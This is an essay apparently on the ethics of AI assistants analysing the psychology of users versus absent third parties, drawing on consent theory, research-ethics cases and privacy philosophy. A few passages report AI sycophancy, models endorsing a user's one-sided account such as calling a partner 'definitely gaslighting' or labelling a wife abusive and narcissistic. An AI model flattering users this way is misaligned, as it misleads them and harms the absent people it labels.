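# Whether AI assistants should treat psychological analysis of the user and of other people differently

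## What counts as analysing yourself and what counts as analysing someone else

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to understand themselves and other people. Sometimes a user asks about themselves, for example by describing a bad week and asking why the same argument keeps happening. Very often the user asks about someone else, such as a boyfriend, mother or manager, who is not in the conversation and usually does not know about it. Whether an assistant should handle the second kind of request differently from the first is a question in the ethics of AI, though much of the argument is older than AI. Psychiatrists have disagreed for decades about what they may say about people they have never examined, and nearly everyone has discussed one friend with another without the first one knowing.

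Analysis is self-directed when a user asks for a psychological interpretation of their own mind or behaviour, and other-directed when they ask for one of someone else's. A third party is anyone under discussion other than the user and the assistant. The person analysed is whoever the interpretation is about, whether the user or a third party. An inference is a conclusion about a person that does not appear in the material supplied. Diagnosis, in the narrow sense, is the claim that a person has, or probably has, a named mental disorder. These definitions leave more cases unclear than one might expect.

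### What people ask for

The smallest request is to interpret one message. In *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life*, Haupt (2026) quotes Rachel Wood, a cyberpsychology expert, on the typical case, in which a user pastes in a text from a new boyfriend and asks what it really means. The other person doesn't have to be someone close. *Reading Too Much Into It?* (2026), a study of how language models interpret ambiguous behaviour, includes generated scenarios about a brother who stops eating to ask about a remark on their father and a phone agent who says "I hear you" and then puts the caller on hold.

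Haupt also lists broader questions about character, such as whether a boyfriend is a narcissist or has lost interest, or whether a girlfriend habitually guilt-trips people. One text message is weak evidence for answering such questions, but some users supply much more. For *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, Wang and Luppi (2026) gathered 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic communication. In one, a Business Insider writer describes uploading the full chat history of her relationship and asking the model to evaluate how the couple communicated.

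Other users want a prediction. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave three models 24 ambiguous situations. In one, a woman laughed all evening and then said goodbye without mentioning another meeting. Google Gemini's answer treated the laughter as the decisive signal and gave "a strong possibility" that she wanted to meet again.

Saying that someone has a named disorder is more serious. *What ChatGPT Gets Wrong About Therapy* (2026), a clinical psychologist's post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), describes a husband who rushed into couples therapy with a printout of his version of an argument with his wife and ChatGPT's commentary on it. The commentary described her communication as "abusive" and listed possible traits of narcissistic personality disorder. In everyday speech, people call anyone vain and selfish a "narcissist", so a user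 who asks whether an ex is one may want a character sketch but get something closer to a diagnosis.

Sometimes the user wants a document to show someone else. Jimmie Manning, a professor of communication studies, told Haupt about young people who use AI to build "receipts", analyses of what a friend or boyfriend said, to use as proof in a quarrel. A teenager might paste in a text from her mother, ask whether her parents are unreasonably strict, and then show them the answer.

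Requests for analysis of oneself cover much the same range. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that as many as 77% of US psychologists told the American Psychological Association that their patients use AI, and that some of those patients try to diagnose themselves. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a user who asked whether their own texts were anxious and clingy, and another who asked for an estimate of their intelligence based on a piece of writing. Claude Mythos Preview declined to give the estimate because it had too little information. No third party was involved, so an assistant can have reasons to decline that don't depend on whether the request is about the user or someone else.

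People were analysing one another before chatbots existed. *AI Gossip* (2025) describes gossip as talk that judges an absent person against some norm, often unfavourably. The philosopher Ellie Anderson, whom Wang and Luppi cite, describes women meeting with friends to decode men's "scarce words" and work out replies. Assistants now help with this too, and anyone who thinks such analysis is suspect in itself has to explain what was wrong with friends doing it. Wang and Luppi do see a difference, because each partner can ask about a friend the other confides in, whereas the assistant's involvement stays invisible unless the user discloses it.

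### How often they ask

The companies that hold the conversations have not published a figure for analysis of other people. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that OpenAI's 2025 study put relationships and personal reflection in a single category, which made up 1.9% of messages. OpenAI's researchers called this share "fairly small" (quoted in The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*), though it amounts to more than 47 million of the 2.5 billion messages sent each day. The category includes both a woman working through her own grief and a woman analysing her sister's. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), with usage figures up to September 2026, doesn't separate the two either. It sorts messages by topic and by whether the user is asking, doing or expressing something, but not by whom the messages concern.

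Anthropic sampled a million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from distinct users, and found roughly 38,000 in which someone wanted personal guidance. Relationships were the main topic in 12% of those, or about 0.7% of the 639,000. That figure is a poor guide to how much psychological analysis goes on. The classifier selected conversations in which people asked what they should do, so "what did he mean by this?" would probably not count on its own, and questions about a boss or a child would mostly fall under career or parenting. The figure also includes some relationship questions that involve hardly any psychology.

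Surveys, which count people instead of messages, give much larger numbers. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), at Elon University, found that 27% of US adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with AI. Of those users, 53% agreed that they turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 50% that they use it to talk through their own problems or feelings. That is about one in seven online adults for each use. This is the closest available comparison of the two kinds of request, and the shares are nearly equal, though advice on a difficult situation need not include analysing anyone's psychology. In the same group, 29% had talked to AI about problems in their personal relationships and 26% about problems at work. Such use may be more common among young people. Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* reports a survey by Match Group,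 the owner of Tinder, which found that almost half of Generation Z uses AI for dating advice.

The logs and the surveys are compatible, since someone who asks an assistant about her brother twice a year would answer "yes" in a survey but add almost nothing to a month of logs. Analysis of other people is probably a small share of what assistants do but familiar to tens of millions of people.

### Four questions inside one

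Whether an analysis is of "self" or "other" involves four questions: whom it is about, who supplied the material, who receives the result, and who is affected by it. In a simple self-directed request, the user is the answer to all four, but in most other requests the answers involve more than one person.

The wording of a question can be misleading about whom the analysis concerns. One of the prompts that Yuan and colleagues used describes a supervisor who has been cold in two meetings and ends, "Am I overthinking this?" The user is asking about their own mind, but nobody can answer without taking some view of the supervisor's.

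The user always types or pastes the material, but the words may be someone else's. *Should ChatGPT Write Your Breakup Text?* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had ended a romance or a close friendship. One said she would feel bad about putting the other person's messages into an AI system because "it's also their texts", and another wanted the other person's permission first. Personal data often concern several people. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models protect such shared information, cites the case of a journalist who pasted in WhatsApp messages containing other people's details to get help with an article.

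If the user only describes what happened and pastes nothing, the other person may lose less privacy, but the assistant has worse evidence because it hears only from someone with a stake in the matter. Such one-sided accounts encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. Anthropic gives the example of a model agreeing that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user, based only on the user's word. Who tells the story can matter even when the person analysed stays the same. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, 13 of 36 responses to first-person accounts reinforced the narrator's own reading of events, compared with 7 of 36 when a detached narrator described a comparable situation. These numbers are small and come from early-2025 models, so they only suggest an effect.

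Usually only the user sees the analysis. The teenager's receipts and the husband's printout are exceptions, and in both cases sharing the analysis turned it into a weapon. Sharing can also be cooperative. One couple in Wang and Luppi's collection, who kept arguing about chores, used ChatGPT's voice mode to "translate" each of them to the other, so both were analysed and both heard the result.

Effects are the hardest to assign in advance, because analysing one person can affect another. If an assistant analyses a user's journal and traces her troubles to her mother, the user may call her mother less often. Analysing other people can also change the user. For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had used AI for advice on dealing with others. Richard, who is blind, told them that his parents had refused to let him attend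 his grandfather's funeral, and he believed they saw him as a burden. The assistant suggested that they knew how sensitive he was, wanted to spare him more grief than he could bear, and thought a crowded funeral might be unsafe for him. This analysis of his parents was based only on their son's account and could have been wrong, but Richard became more willing to talk to them, and they grew closer.

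Psychological requests are not the only ones that affect other people. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The user differs from the third party in authority, because the user is a principal, someone whose instructions the assistant acts on. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the third party a non-user, someone with interests in the outcome but no say in the conversation.

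Nobody has counted how many requests mix self and other, but such requests were the norm in Wan and Hwang's interviews. Participants typically began by asking the assistant to analyse a situation, which meant both gauging the other person's thoughts and reflecting on their own part, and then asked what to do. The Business Insider writer who uploaded her chat history learned from the model that her boyfriend was the better communicator. An NPR reporter, whose story Michigan Public carried, recorded a quarrel with her boyfriend, with his agreement, and uploaded the transcript. The first answers described her as the one doing the emotional work. Later she asked ChatGPT about herself, using a text he had written as the evidence. Her question was "What's missing on my end?", and she found the reply accurate.

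A question about a partner is often a question about whether to stay in the relationship, and a private journal describes many people who never agreed to be in it. An assistant that tried to answer only the part of such requests that concerns the user would have trouble telling where that part ends.

### Seven requests

The seven requests below are invented. The answers to the four questions vary between them, so a rule that looks sensible for one can be tested on the others.

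| Request | About whom | Source of the material | Who receives the result | Who bears the effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A user uploads a private journal: "What patterns hold me back?" | The user, and the people in the journal | The user's own words | The user | Mainly the user |
| 2. A user pastes in a partner's text: "What does he mean?" | The partner | The partner's words | The user | Both partners |
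| 3. A user describes a past relationship: "Is my ex a narcissist?" | The ex | The user's account | The user | The user, and the ex if the label travels |
| 4. A user wants a scored psychological report on an ex, to send to her relatives | The ex | The user's account, perhaps with her messages | The ex's relatives | Mainly the ex |
| 5. A user's partner controls the money and the phone: "Is this abuse?" | The partner's conduct, and the user's situation | The user's account | The user | Above all the user |
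| 6. A manager wants a profile of an employee from work messages | The employee | The employee's words | The manager | Mainly the employee |
| 7. A parent asks what explains a child's behaviour | The child | The parent's account | The parent | The child, and the family |

Requests 3 and 4 could concern the same woman and rest on the same story, and they differ mostly in who would read the analysis. Reports like the one in request 4 exist, as the lawsuit Doe v. OpenAI shows. Request 5 appears to be about someone else, but the user has the most to lose from a refusal. The manager in request 6 and the parent in request 7 both have power over the person analysed, but the parent also has a duty to understand the child, who may be too young to give or withhold permission.

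People tend to take one of four positions on such cases. Some would judge every analysis by the same standards of accuracy and care, whoever it concerns. Others put consent first and treat the two kinds of analysis differently, because users can give informed consent (the voluntary permission of a competent person who understands what they are permitting) to analysis of themselves but not of anyone else. A third group considers the output and its use, and would let an assistant interpret a text, whoever wrote it, but not produce a diagnosis or a dossier meant for circulation. The strictest view is that an assistant should refuse to analyse third parties at all, which would rule out the report in request 4 and leave the user in request 5 without an answer.

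## What a user can consent to, and what only the other person can

A user may have agreed to be analysed when her ex has not. How much this matters depends on what consent is and what it changes. Most of the careful thinking on both questions comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers do things that would be assault without permission.

### What consent is and what it does

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* traces the modern emphasis on patients' autonomy partly to Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, whose *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) sets out five elements of informed consent. The doctor discloses what the patient needs to know, the patient understands it, nobody coerces or manipulates her, she is competent to decide, and she authorises the doctor to go ahead. Authorising is more than complying, so a patient who rolls up his sleeve because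 a nurse told him to may not have authorised anything.

Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish between a person's act of consenting and the consent an institution recognises. A hospital may hold a valid consent form that the patient signed without reading. A fifteen-year-old may fully understand a treatment and authorise it, yet her decision may have no legal effect.

*The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996) compares consent to magic because a nod can remove an obligation that bound someone else a moment before. *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* (Healey, 2018) gives a more exact account, in which valid consent cancels a duty that someone owes to the person consenting. That duty corresponds to a claim-right, which is the consenting person's right that someone else act, or refrain from acting, in a certain way towards them. If a woman lets a barber cut her hair, for example, he no longer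 wrongs her by touching it.

Consent does not remove duties owed to other people. In one of Healey's examples, X lets Y eat her salad, but Y has promised Z that he won't. Y does not wrong X by eating it, but he still wrongs Z. Consent also does not cancel every duty to the person who gives it. A patient may tell a surgeon that either of two operations will do, but she still wrongs him if she picks the one she thinks is much worse for him, because he never released her from her duty of care. By the same reasoning, a user who asks for an analysis of her journal does not waive any of her mother's claims, and she is still owed a careful answer herself.

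Consent also requires a right that the person can waive. A householder can tell passers-by that they may glance at his front garden, but this changes nothing because he never had a right to demand that they look away.

### The argument from consent

On this account of consent, the case for treating the two kinds of analysis differently runs as follows:

1. Analysing someone's psychology wrongs them unless they have permitted it.
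2. A user can permit an analysis of herself, and does so by asking for it.
3. The third party has given no permission.
4. So other-directed analysis lacks a permission that self-directed analysis has, and it wrongs the third party.

Even if all of this is true, it doesn't follow that an assistant should refuse. Without the other person's consent, the duty not to analyse them remains, but other reasons may outweigh it. The user whose partner controls her money and her phone has very strong reasons. Still, the argument would require a justification from anyone who wants another person analysed, but not from users asking about themselves.

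### Whether there is a claim to waive

Analyzing someone probably doesn't require their permission. People interpret one another all day without asking. A man decides that his brother is sulking, or a new employee works out which of her colleagues is afraid of the boss. If this wronged the person being interpreted, nearly everyone would be wronging nearly everyone they know, which seems unlikely.

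A medical example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry supports the same conclusion. A doctor who examines a man's testicles for cancer without his consent commits a serious wrong, but a doctor who checks a mole on his cheek for cancer by looking hard at it from across the desk may not need consent at all. The doctor may learn something equally grave in both cases, so the wrong can't lie in finding out and seems to lie in how the doctor got access. A text message that a boyfriend chose to send is more like the cheek, and a diary that someone took from his drawer is more like the examination. On this view, he has a claim against the taking of the diary, but it is much less clear that he has one against what anybody thinks about the text.

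Someone who accepts all this about brothers and colleagues might still say that a machine is different because of its skill, records or scale.

Skill at reading people doesn't seem to be enough on its own to require the other person's consent, since perceptive people need no more permission than obtuse ones. It could matter when it defeats a choice the other person has made about what to reveal. People decide what to put in a message with a rough idea of what a reader can learn from it. If a model could reliably detect a mood disorder from someone's punctuation, the sender would have disclosed something he had every reason to think he had kept private. He would have grounds to object to unexpected and revealing inferences like that one, but not to a remark that he sounds tired.

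The nearest parallel to such an inference comes from genetics. Researchers studying families often lack one parent's DNA, so they reconstruct it statistically from the child's and the other parent's. If the father's DNA is missing, they infer half of his genotype from what the child inherited and fill in the rest with population averages. The father gave no sample, and everyone who did give one consented. *Imputing Parental Genotypes Through Mendelian Imputation* (van de Weijer, Bassett and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless argues that the result is the father's personal data and that researchers need his consent. It holds inaccurate results to the same standard, because a wrong genotype is still linked to an identifiable man and can expose him to discrimination.

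On Healey's account, the child can waive only the child's own claims, so the child's consent does not waive anyone else's, even though the certain half of the reconstruction is the child's own DNA. van de Weijer and colleagues answer the appeal to consent differently, by saying that few donors realise researchers can use their samples this way. Their answer is weaker because it would fail as soon as researchers explained the method to the child.

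How far the parallel holds depends on what happens to the result. Van de Weijer and colleagues accept that much ordinary genetics reveals something about relatives. They are troubled by this method because it produces an explicit model of one parent, which researchers can store and share. Iceland's data protection authority drew a similar line. It refused to let the company deCODE link hospital records to the reconstructed genotypes of people who had never volunteered, unless those people consented. It did permit a later design that computed the genotypes during an analysis and never stored them. If the claim comes from keeping a record, then a lasting profile of an ex needs her permission and a passing answer about her may not. Her claim would then be against having a file kept on her, which is narrower than a claim against being analysed.

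Scale is the hardest of the three to turn into a complaint that any particular person could make. If analyzing one man does not wrong him, analyzing a million men separately does not wrong any of them, though the practice might be bad for society in other ways. That would change if a company pooled what a man's former wife, sister and manager had each told its assistant about him, which no friend of theirs could do. This is a good reason to forbid pooling, but it does not make a single answer to a single user any more objectionable.

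### The father and the twin survey

American research regulators had to decide whether a person has a claim on researchers merely because someone else has described him to them. *Secondary subjects still need IRB consideration* (2003) reports that in the summer of 1998 a father opened an envelope from Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) and found a questionnaire from a long-running twin study. *Are third parties due protection?* (2006) adds that it was addressed to his college-age daughter and contained sensitive questions about her, her twin and him. One question was reportedly whether he suffered from depression. He complained to the federal government that he had never given anyone permission to gather such information about him.

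The federal Office for Protection from Research Risks agreed that the university had violated his privacy, according to the American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG 2000). The office found that VCU's institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, should have considered the risk to relatives. On 11 January 2000, it suspended all of the university's research on human subjects, not only the twin study. It lifted the suspension on 31 January, but existing studies could not resume until an outside board in Washington State had reviewed them again. The boards had approved about 1,100 studies by the time the office closed the case that December, according to VCU (2000).

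The suspension had causes beyond the father's complaint, though people often say the university was shut down because nobody asked him. VCU (2000) attributed the suspension to administrative failings in its review board, and Ann Nichols-Casebolt, who later chaired the university's board for social and behavioural research, called the complaint "a precipitating event" and not the only issue. The regulators faulted the board for not properly considering whether the father was a research subject but, as ASHG pointed out to its members, they did not set a general rule that relatives must consent. The case is good support for considering the interests of a described person, but weak support for giving that person a veto.

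Researchers were alarmed anyway, and by early 2001 some had stopped collecting information about relatives until the question was settled, according to VCU's *National forum will debate 'third party' research data* (2001). Family histories had helped establish that breast cancer runs in families. ASHG argued that relatives were not research subjects because what a daughter knows about her father is already shared within the family, so it is not strictly private, and because it is only hearsay until someone checks the medical records.

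Neither reason is strong. A family can share a secret that it would be wrong to pass on, which is the intuition behind contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's view that information should flow by the norms of the setting it came from. On hearsay, Fisher (2006), in *Privacy and Ethics in Pediatric Environmental Health Research*, endorses the argument that scientists who build a study on second-hand reports have to defend those reports as valid data, so they can hardly dismiss them as unreliable when the relatives object. Similarly, an assistant that has just told a user, on her word alone, that her ex shows a pattern of manipulation can't then excuse itself by saying her account was only hearsay.

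The regulations allowed a compromise. The Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on people, counted someone as a human subject if an investigator obtained identifiable private information about them. In *JAMA* in 2001, the paediatrician and bioethicist Jeffrey Botkin examined how that definition applied to relatives in surveys and family studies. Relatives who meet it have the same protections as any other subject, but a board can waive the requirement for their consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm their rights or welfare, and the research couldn't practicably go ahead otherwise. The board must also see that they receive further information afterwards where appropriate. After the VCU case, the University of Minnesota began to write down such waivers, which it had previously left implicit.

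Federal advisers then tried to define when a relative becomes a research subject. NIH's *Protection of Third Party Information in Research* (2001), a set of recommendations rather than policy, treated what participants say about relatives as "contextual" when it was background to the participants' own lives. It considered such information generally not private, so the relative was not a subject. But it recommended recruiting the relative into the study if researchers needed to verify what the participant believed about them. NIH also thought that a label such as "father" or "spouse" does not usually make a person readily identifiable. Nichols-Casebolt's board at VCU disagreed, sensibly reasoning that "mother" refers to only one person when the participant's name is known.

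The following month, *Clarification of the Status of Third Parties When Referenced by Human Subjects* (2002), from the federal advisory committee NHRPAC, agreed that a person does not become a research subject just because a participant mentions them. It told review boards to consider how much information a study collects about the third party, how sensitive it is, whether researchers can record it without revealing who the person is, and whether treating that person as a subject would affect the original participant. Felice Levine, who co-chaired the working group behind the advice, gave the example of a study of spouse abuse, in which nobody would consider telling the abusive husband about the research to get his permission.

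The distinction between background and target also works well for assistants. When a user describes her mother's temper to explain why she herself avoids arguments, the mother is background. When she asks whether her mother has a personality disorder, the answer depends on facts about the mother, and by NIH's reasoning the mother is the person to ask. The wording of the Common Rule has also moved closer to what assistants do. The version in OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021) covers investigators who generate identifiable private information as well as those who obtain it, and an inference about a named person is generated information.

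But a chat differs from a study because researchers choose their questions and collect answers for their own purposes, whereas the user brings the problem and wants help with it. A chat may be more like a doctor taking a family history or a therapist hearing about a patient's husband, and neither of them asks the relatives first. Cynthia Dunn, who had worked at the board that took over VCU's reviews, said that when identifiable family information is for patient care, "people look the other way". She may have meant this as a complaint, but it also describes a settled practice that few people want to end.

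### What users permit when they ask about themselves

The usual reason for letting users authorise analysis of themselves comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill wrote that "over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign," and that society may interfere only with conduct that harms others. He called conduct self-regarding if it directly affects only the person who engages in it, or affects others only with their free consent. Reading an analysis of your own journal seems to fit this definition.

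Critics objected that hardly any conduct affects only the person who engages in it. James Fitzjames Stephen wrote in 1873 that one might as well divide acts into those that happen in time and those that happen in space, since everything we do may affect both ourselves and other people. Mill had anticipated this objection, and his partial answer was that conduct stops being self-regarding when it breaches a definite obligation to an identifiable person. He thought nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. In an influential 1960 reading, J. C. Rees took Mill to be concerned with harm to people's interests and not with every effect on them.

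On this reading, the distinction still holds, but it no longer matches the division between analysing oneself and analysing other people. A daughter who calls home less after analysing her journal leaves her mother worse off, but she has breached no obligation by thinking about her own life. Much thinking about other people breaches no obligation either. Mill held that we may act on a low opinion of someone by avoiding his company, and may even have a duty to warn others about him. A woman who privately concludes that her ex was selfish is within that liberty, but she exceeds it if she sends his employer an invented diagnosis, even if the diagnosis came from an analysis of her own journal.

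Asking for an analysis is good evidence that a user wants one, but the user may not understand what they are permitting. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that a person must understand what she is authorising, as well as agree competently and voluntarily. Even formal consent procedures often fail to secure that understanding. Millum and Bromwich report in *Informed Consent* that studies of clinical research participants show variable and often poor understanding of the risks and of the fact that the treatment is experimental. People using a chatbot probably do no better, and the terms of use they accepted are unlikely to have helped.

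Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even when the person hasn't understood everything that the other side ought to have disclosed. If valid consent required full understanding, much of the analysis users request about themselves would lack it too. A user who knows that she is asking a fallible program what her journal suggests about her has probably understood enough to consent, but one who believes she is getting a clinical assessment has not. Consent also covers an act only under a particular description, so a user who uploads her journal for spelling corrections hasn't agreed to hear about her fear of abandonment.

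Someone in despair who asks what is wrong with her may be in no state to weigh the answer, and so may not be competent to consent to an analysis. An assistant should still respond, with the same duty of care that Healey's surgeon owed after the patient had agreed to either operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that a "no" often binds even when the person lacks the capacity for a valid "yes", so if she says that she doesn't want to be analysed, the assistant should stop.

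In research with children, a guardian gives permission and the child gives assent, which carries moral weight but not the legal force of consent. Fisher recommends that researchers seek both again as the child grows, because young adolescents lack the experience to judge what stored information may mean for them later. She also suggests letting children withdraw their data until they come of age. This arrangement suits a long study better than a chat, because a thirteen-year-old who wants to know why she gets so angry may be angry with the people whose permission she would need.

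### When the other person has not been asked

Third parties sometimes agree to be analyzed, as the couple who argued about chores did. Far more often nobody has asked them, and anyone who defends the analysis has to justify it on grounds other than consent.

The other person's consent might be presumed. People in relationships expect their partners to talk about them, and a husband may be happy for his wife to ask an assistant what his curt text meant. Whether his willingness amounts to permission depends on what consent is, and *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) describes two competing views. On one, consent is a state of mind that exists whether or not the person communicates it, so the wife could be right in guessing that her husband consents. On the other, a person consents only by communicating it, or at least trying to, so he hasn't consented, however well she knows him.

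Either way, a refusal overrides the presumption. Van de Weijer and colleagues would forbid reconstructing the genotype of anyone who has declined or withdrawn. If someone was invited but never answered, a review board would decide whether the relatives' agreement is enough. If the researchers never asked, they should ask. By that standard, most users should talk to their partners first. That is often good advice, but it is useless to a woman whose ex has cut off contact and dangerous to one whose partner is violent.

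Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to if asked, rather than what they have agreed to. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, and the same seems true of permission. Hypothetical consent is more useful as a guide to decent treatment. Most people would probably accept a reading of their message that helped a partner reply kindly, but hardly anyone would accept a scored report on their personality for their relatives to read. Both cases involve a third party, though, and the answers differ because of what the analysis is for.

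The test gives the wrong result for a controlling partner, who would certainly refuse. One can reply that a reasonable man in his position would have no right to object. I think most people would find that convincing, but the reply disregards what he actually wants, so it no longer relies on consent.

That leaves proxy consent, in which one person decides for another who can't. The idea is familiar from medicine. Healey's definition allows for it by letting a parent cancel some duties owed to a child, though Healey adds that how such powers are justified is a difficult question. A manager who wants a profile of an employee can't rely on proxy consent, because a competent adult can decide for himself. A parent asking why a six-year-old has started biting other children has the best claim to it.

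Even a parent's consent on a child's behalf fits imperfectly. In a hospital the doctor proposes and the parent decides, which gives the child some protection from both. A parent using an AI assistant both makes the request and approves it, and may be part of what needs explaining. A parent's authority to consent for a child also shrinks as the child grows up. A sixteen-year-old may be capable of saying that she doesn't want her mother discussing her with a chatbot, and on a strict consent view her refusal should be final. Yet if she has stopped eating, her mother ought to try to find out why, with or without her permission. The mother's responsibility for her daughter explains this better than any consent given on the daughter's behalf.

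## Whether drawing a conclusion about someone can wrong them

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether her ex was depressed during their last year together. She describes him from memory, reads the answer and tells nobody. He never hears about it, and she treats him no differently. His lack of consent matters only if he had some claim against what she did. The plausible claims so far have concerned how she got her material and what records anyone keeps. Two others remain: she may have invaded his privacy by working out something he never told her, or failed to respect him by treating him as a case. If she did neither, a private analysis of an ex is as innocent as a private analysis of oneself, and any objection has to be about what people do with the answer.

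### Three accounts of privacy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates philosophers who treat privacy as control over information about oneself, such as William Parent, from those who treat it as control over other people's access to oneself, such as Ruth Gavison and Anita Allen. The two groups can disagree about a case in which someone leaves a diary on a train and the conductor returns it unread. A control theorist would see a problem because the owner lost control of the diary. Access theorists often would not, because, as Mainz (2022) notes in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, they often think a violation requires someone to actually gain access.

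Neither account of privacy helps much with a boyfriend's text. If privacy is control, he lost some when he sent the text and loses more whenever his girlfriend repeats what he wrote, so people would constantly lose privacy in ordinary conversation. If privacy is limited access, much depends on whether a program has "accessed" a message that no employee will read.

Contextual integrity, the test of whether information flows according to the norms of its setting, avoids both difficulties. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) rejects any general presumption against sharing information about other people. Landlords expect to learn about a tenant's finances, and this violates nobody's privacy, but a man feels betrayed if a close friend passes on the details of his troubled marriage.

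Such a norm specifies the person the information is about (the subject), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Possible terms include the subject's consent, confidentiality, reciprocity and legal compulsion. Her slides *Contextual Integrity* combine all five elements into a single question, such as whether a professor may share a student's poor attendance with the department chair without the student's consent. For request 2, the question is whether a woman may share her boyfriend's text with an AI assistant, without his knowledge, to find out what he means.

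| Parameter | He texts her | She shows a friend | She pastes it into an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Him, and the couple | The same | The same |
| Sender | Him | Her | Her |
| Recipient | Her | Someone who may know him | A program, and the company that runs it |
| Type of information | A message to a partner | The message, then the friend's guess | The message, then a written interpretation |
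| Terms | Confidence between partners | Confidence between friends, which he can also use | The company's terms, which he has not seen |

Pasting differs from showing in the recipient and the terms. The sender changes too, but that happens whenever anybody repeats anything, so it can't be the problem by itself. Nissenbaum considers the defence that a video camera in a public place reveals nothing that passers-by couldn't see. She replies that the people on film can no longer see who is watching them, so the flow of information is no longer reciprocal. The boyfriend is in a similar position, because he may not know that the assistant is there.

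The boyfriend also knows little about what the company keeps. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reports that by September 2025 all the major providers had adopted terms that favoured collecting data unless users opted out. Anthropic was extending its retention of consumer conversations from 30 days to five years for users who didn't opt out. Respondents in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) called chatbot data sensitive and doubted that it would stay private. If users have such doubts about their own secrets, the boyfriend may reasonably have them about his.

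Nissenbaum treats a departure from existing norms as a reason against a practice, but not a decisive one. She then compares the old and new flows of information by the interests of those affected, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. Her example of the last is medicine, where patients who fear that their records will leak may lie to their doctors, which defeats the purpose of medical care. Lovers who expected an assistant to go through every text might similarly start writing to each other more guardedly. But understanding each other is a large part of what a relationship is for, and a girlfriend who grasps what a curt message meant can answer it better. That benefit probably outweighs the harm when the assistant analyzes a single puzzling text. The case is weaker for the whole chat history, because the boyfriend loses more and most of the messages weren't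 puzzling.

All five parameters would be the same, though, whether a woman wants to answer kindly or wants something to use against the other person. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth, the use to which the recipient puts the information, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. Her main reason is that companies can get around restrictions on data by buying one another, but requests 3 and 4 are also a good reason to add it.

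### Conclusions from what someone has revealed

The boyfriend wrote "Fine, do what you want," and the assistant's reply suggests that he feels taken for granted, which he never said. Nissenbaum compares such inferences to a food chain, with higher-order information feeding on lower-order information. In her best-known example, the retailer Target worked out from shopping records which of its customers were pregnant. Companies tend to assume that if they may hold the records, they may also hold whatever they infer from them. Nissenbaum thinks there is a better case that the norms for information about pregnancy apply however the retailer obtained it, and that they may even justify restricting what it does with data about vitamin purchases.

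A label can add information even when the facts behind it were already known. Data brokers invented the category "rural everlasting" for older, less educated rural people with low net worth, which let companies treat the people in it differently. Nissenbaum sees no sharp distinction between labels like this and natural ones like heart disease, since both sort people for special attention. If an assistant tells a woman that her boyfriend is "emotionally unavailable," she may learn nothing new about his conduct, but she now has a category to put him in.

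Whether any of this violates a right is a harder question. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user if one of them seemed to be having a hard time. The app did this without telling those people or asking their permission. *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018) recounts that the charity saw no privacy issue because the tweets were public, and that it permanently took the app down nine days after the launch. People were angry even though Radar analyzed others on behalf of acquaintances with kind motives.

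The charity's defence has support in philosophy. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that someone who shows others a picture, or carelessly leaves it where they can hardly avoid seeing it, has waived the right to keep it private. Presumably the waiver also covers whatever viewers can tell from the picture. Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody waives a right by accident. Someone who drives off in another person's car is a thief even if the owner foolishly left the keys in it. On their view, people waive privacy only over what they meant to reveal. They imagine an actress, Annabel, who posts her DNA sequence online to encourage donations to research, without realising that a specialist can tell from it that she has a rare disorder. They hold that a researcher who notices the disorder and tells the newspapers violates her right to privacy, even though she published the sequence herself.

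Rumbold and Wilson apply this reasoning to private life. They argue that if Sherlock Holmes meets Annabel at a party and tries to deduce her illness from her anecdotes, he infringes her right even if he tells no one. Someone who studies his sister's behaviour at a family meal to find out whether she has lost her job also infringes her right, if he knows that she is hiding it. But they hold that nobody has a duty to avoid an inference he can't help making, or to guess at secrets he has no reason to suspect. An infringement may also be justified, for instance if the family needs to know about the job to support her. They exempt judgements of character, because they think that whether someone is wise or decent is for the moral community to decide and is not that person's private information.

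Under these qualifications, some requests about third parties are more doubtful than others. A user who asks "What does he mean?" usually wants to know what her boyfriend was trying to convey, perhaps clumsily, so an answer doesn't expose anything he wanted to keep private. If she asks "Is he depressed?", the answer may reveal something he was trying to hide. Similarly, "Was my ex selfish?" calls for a judgement of character, which is permissible, while "Does my ex have narcissistic personality disorder?" is about her health. An assistant that answers "Is my ex a narcissist?" in clinical terms turns a permissible question about character into a doubtful one about health.

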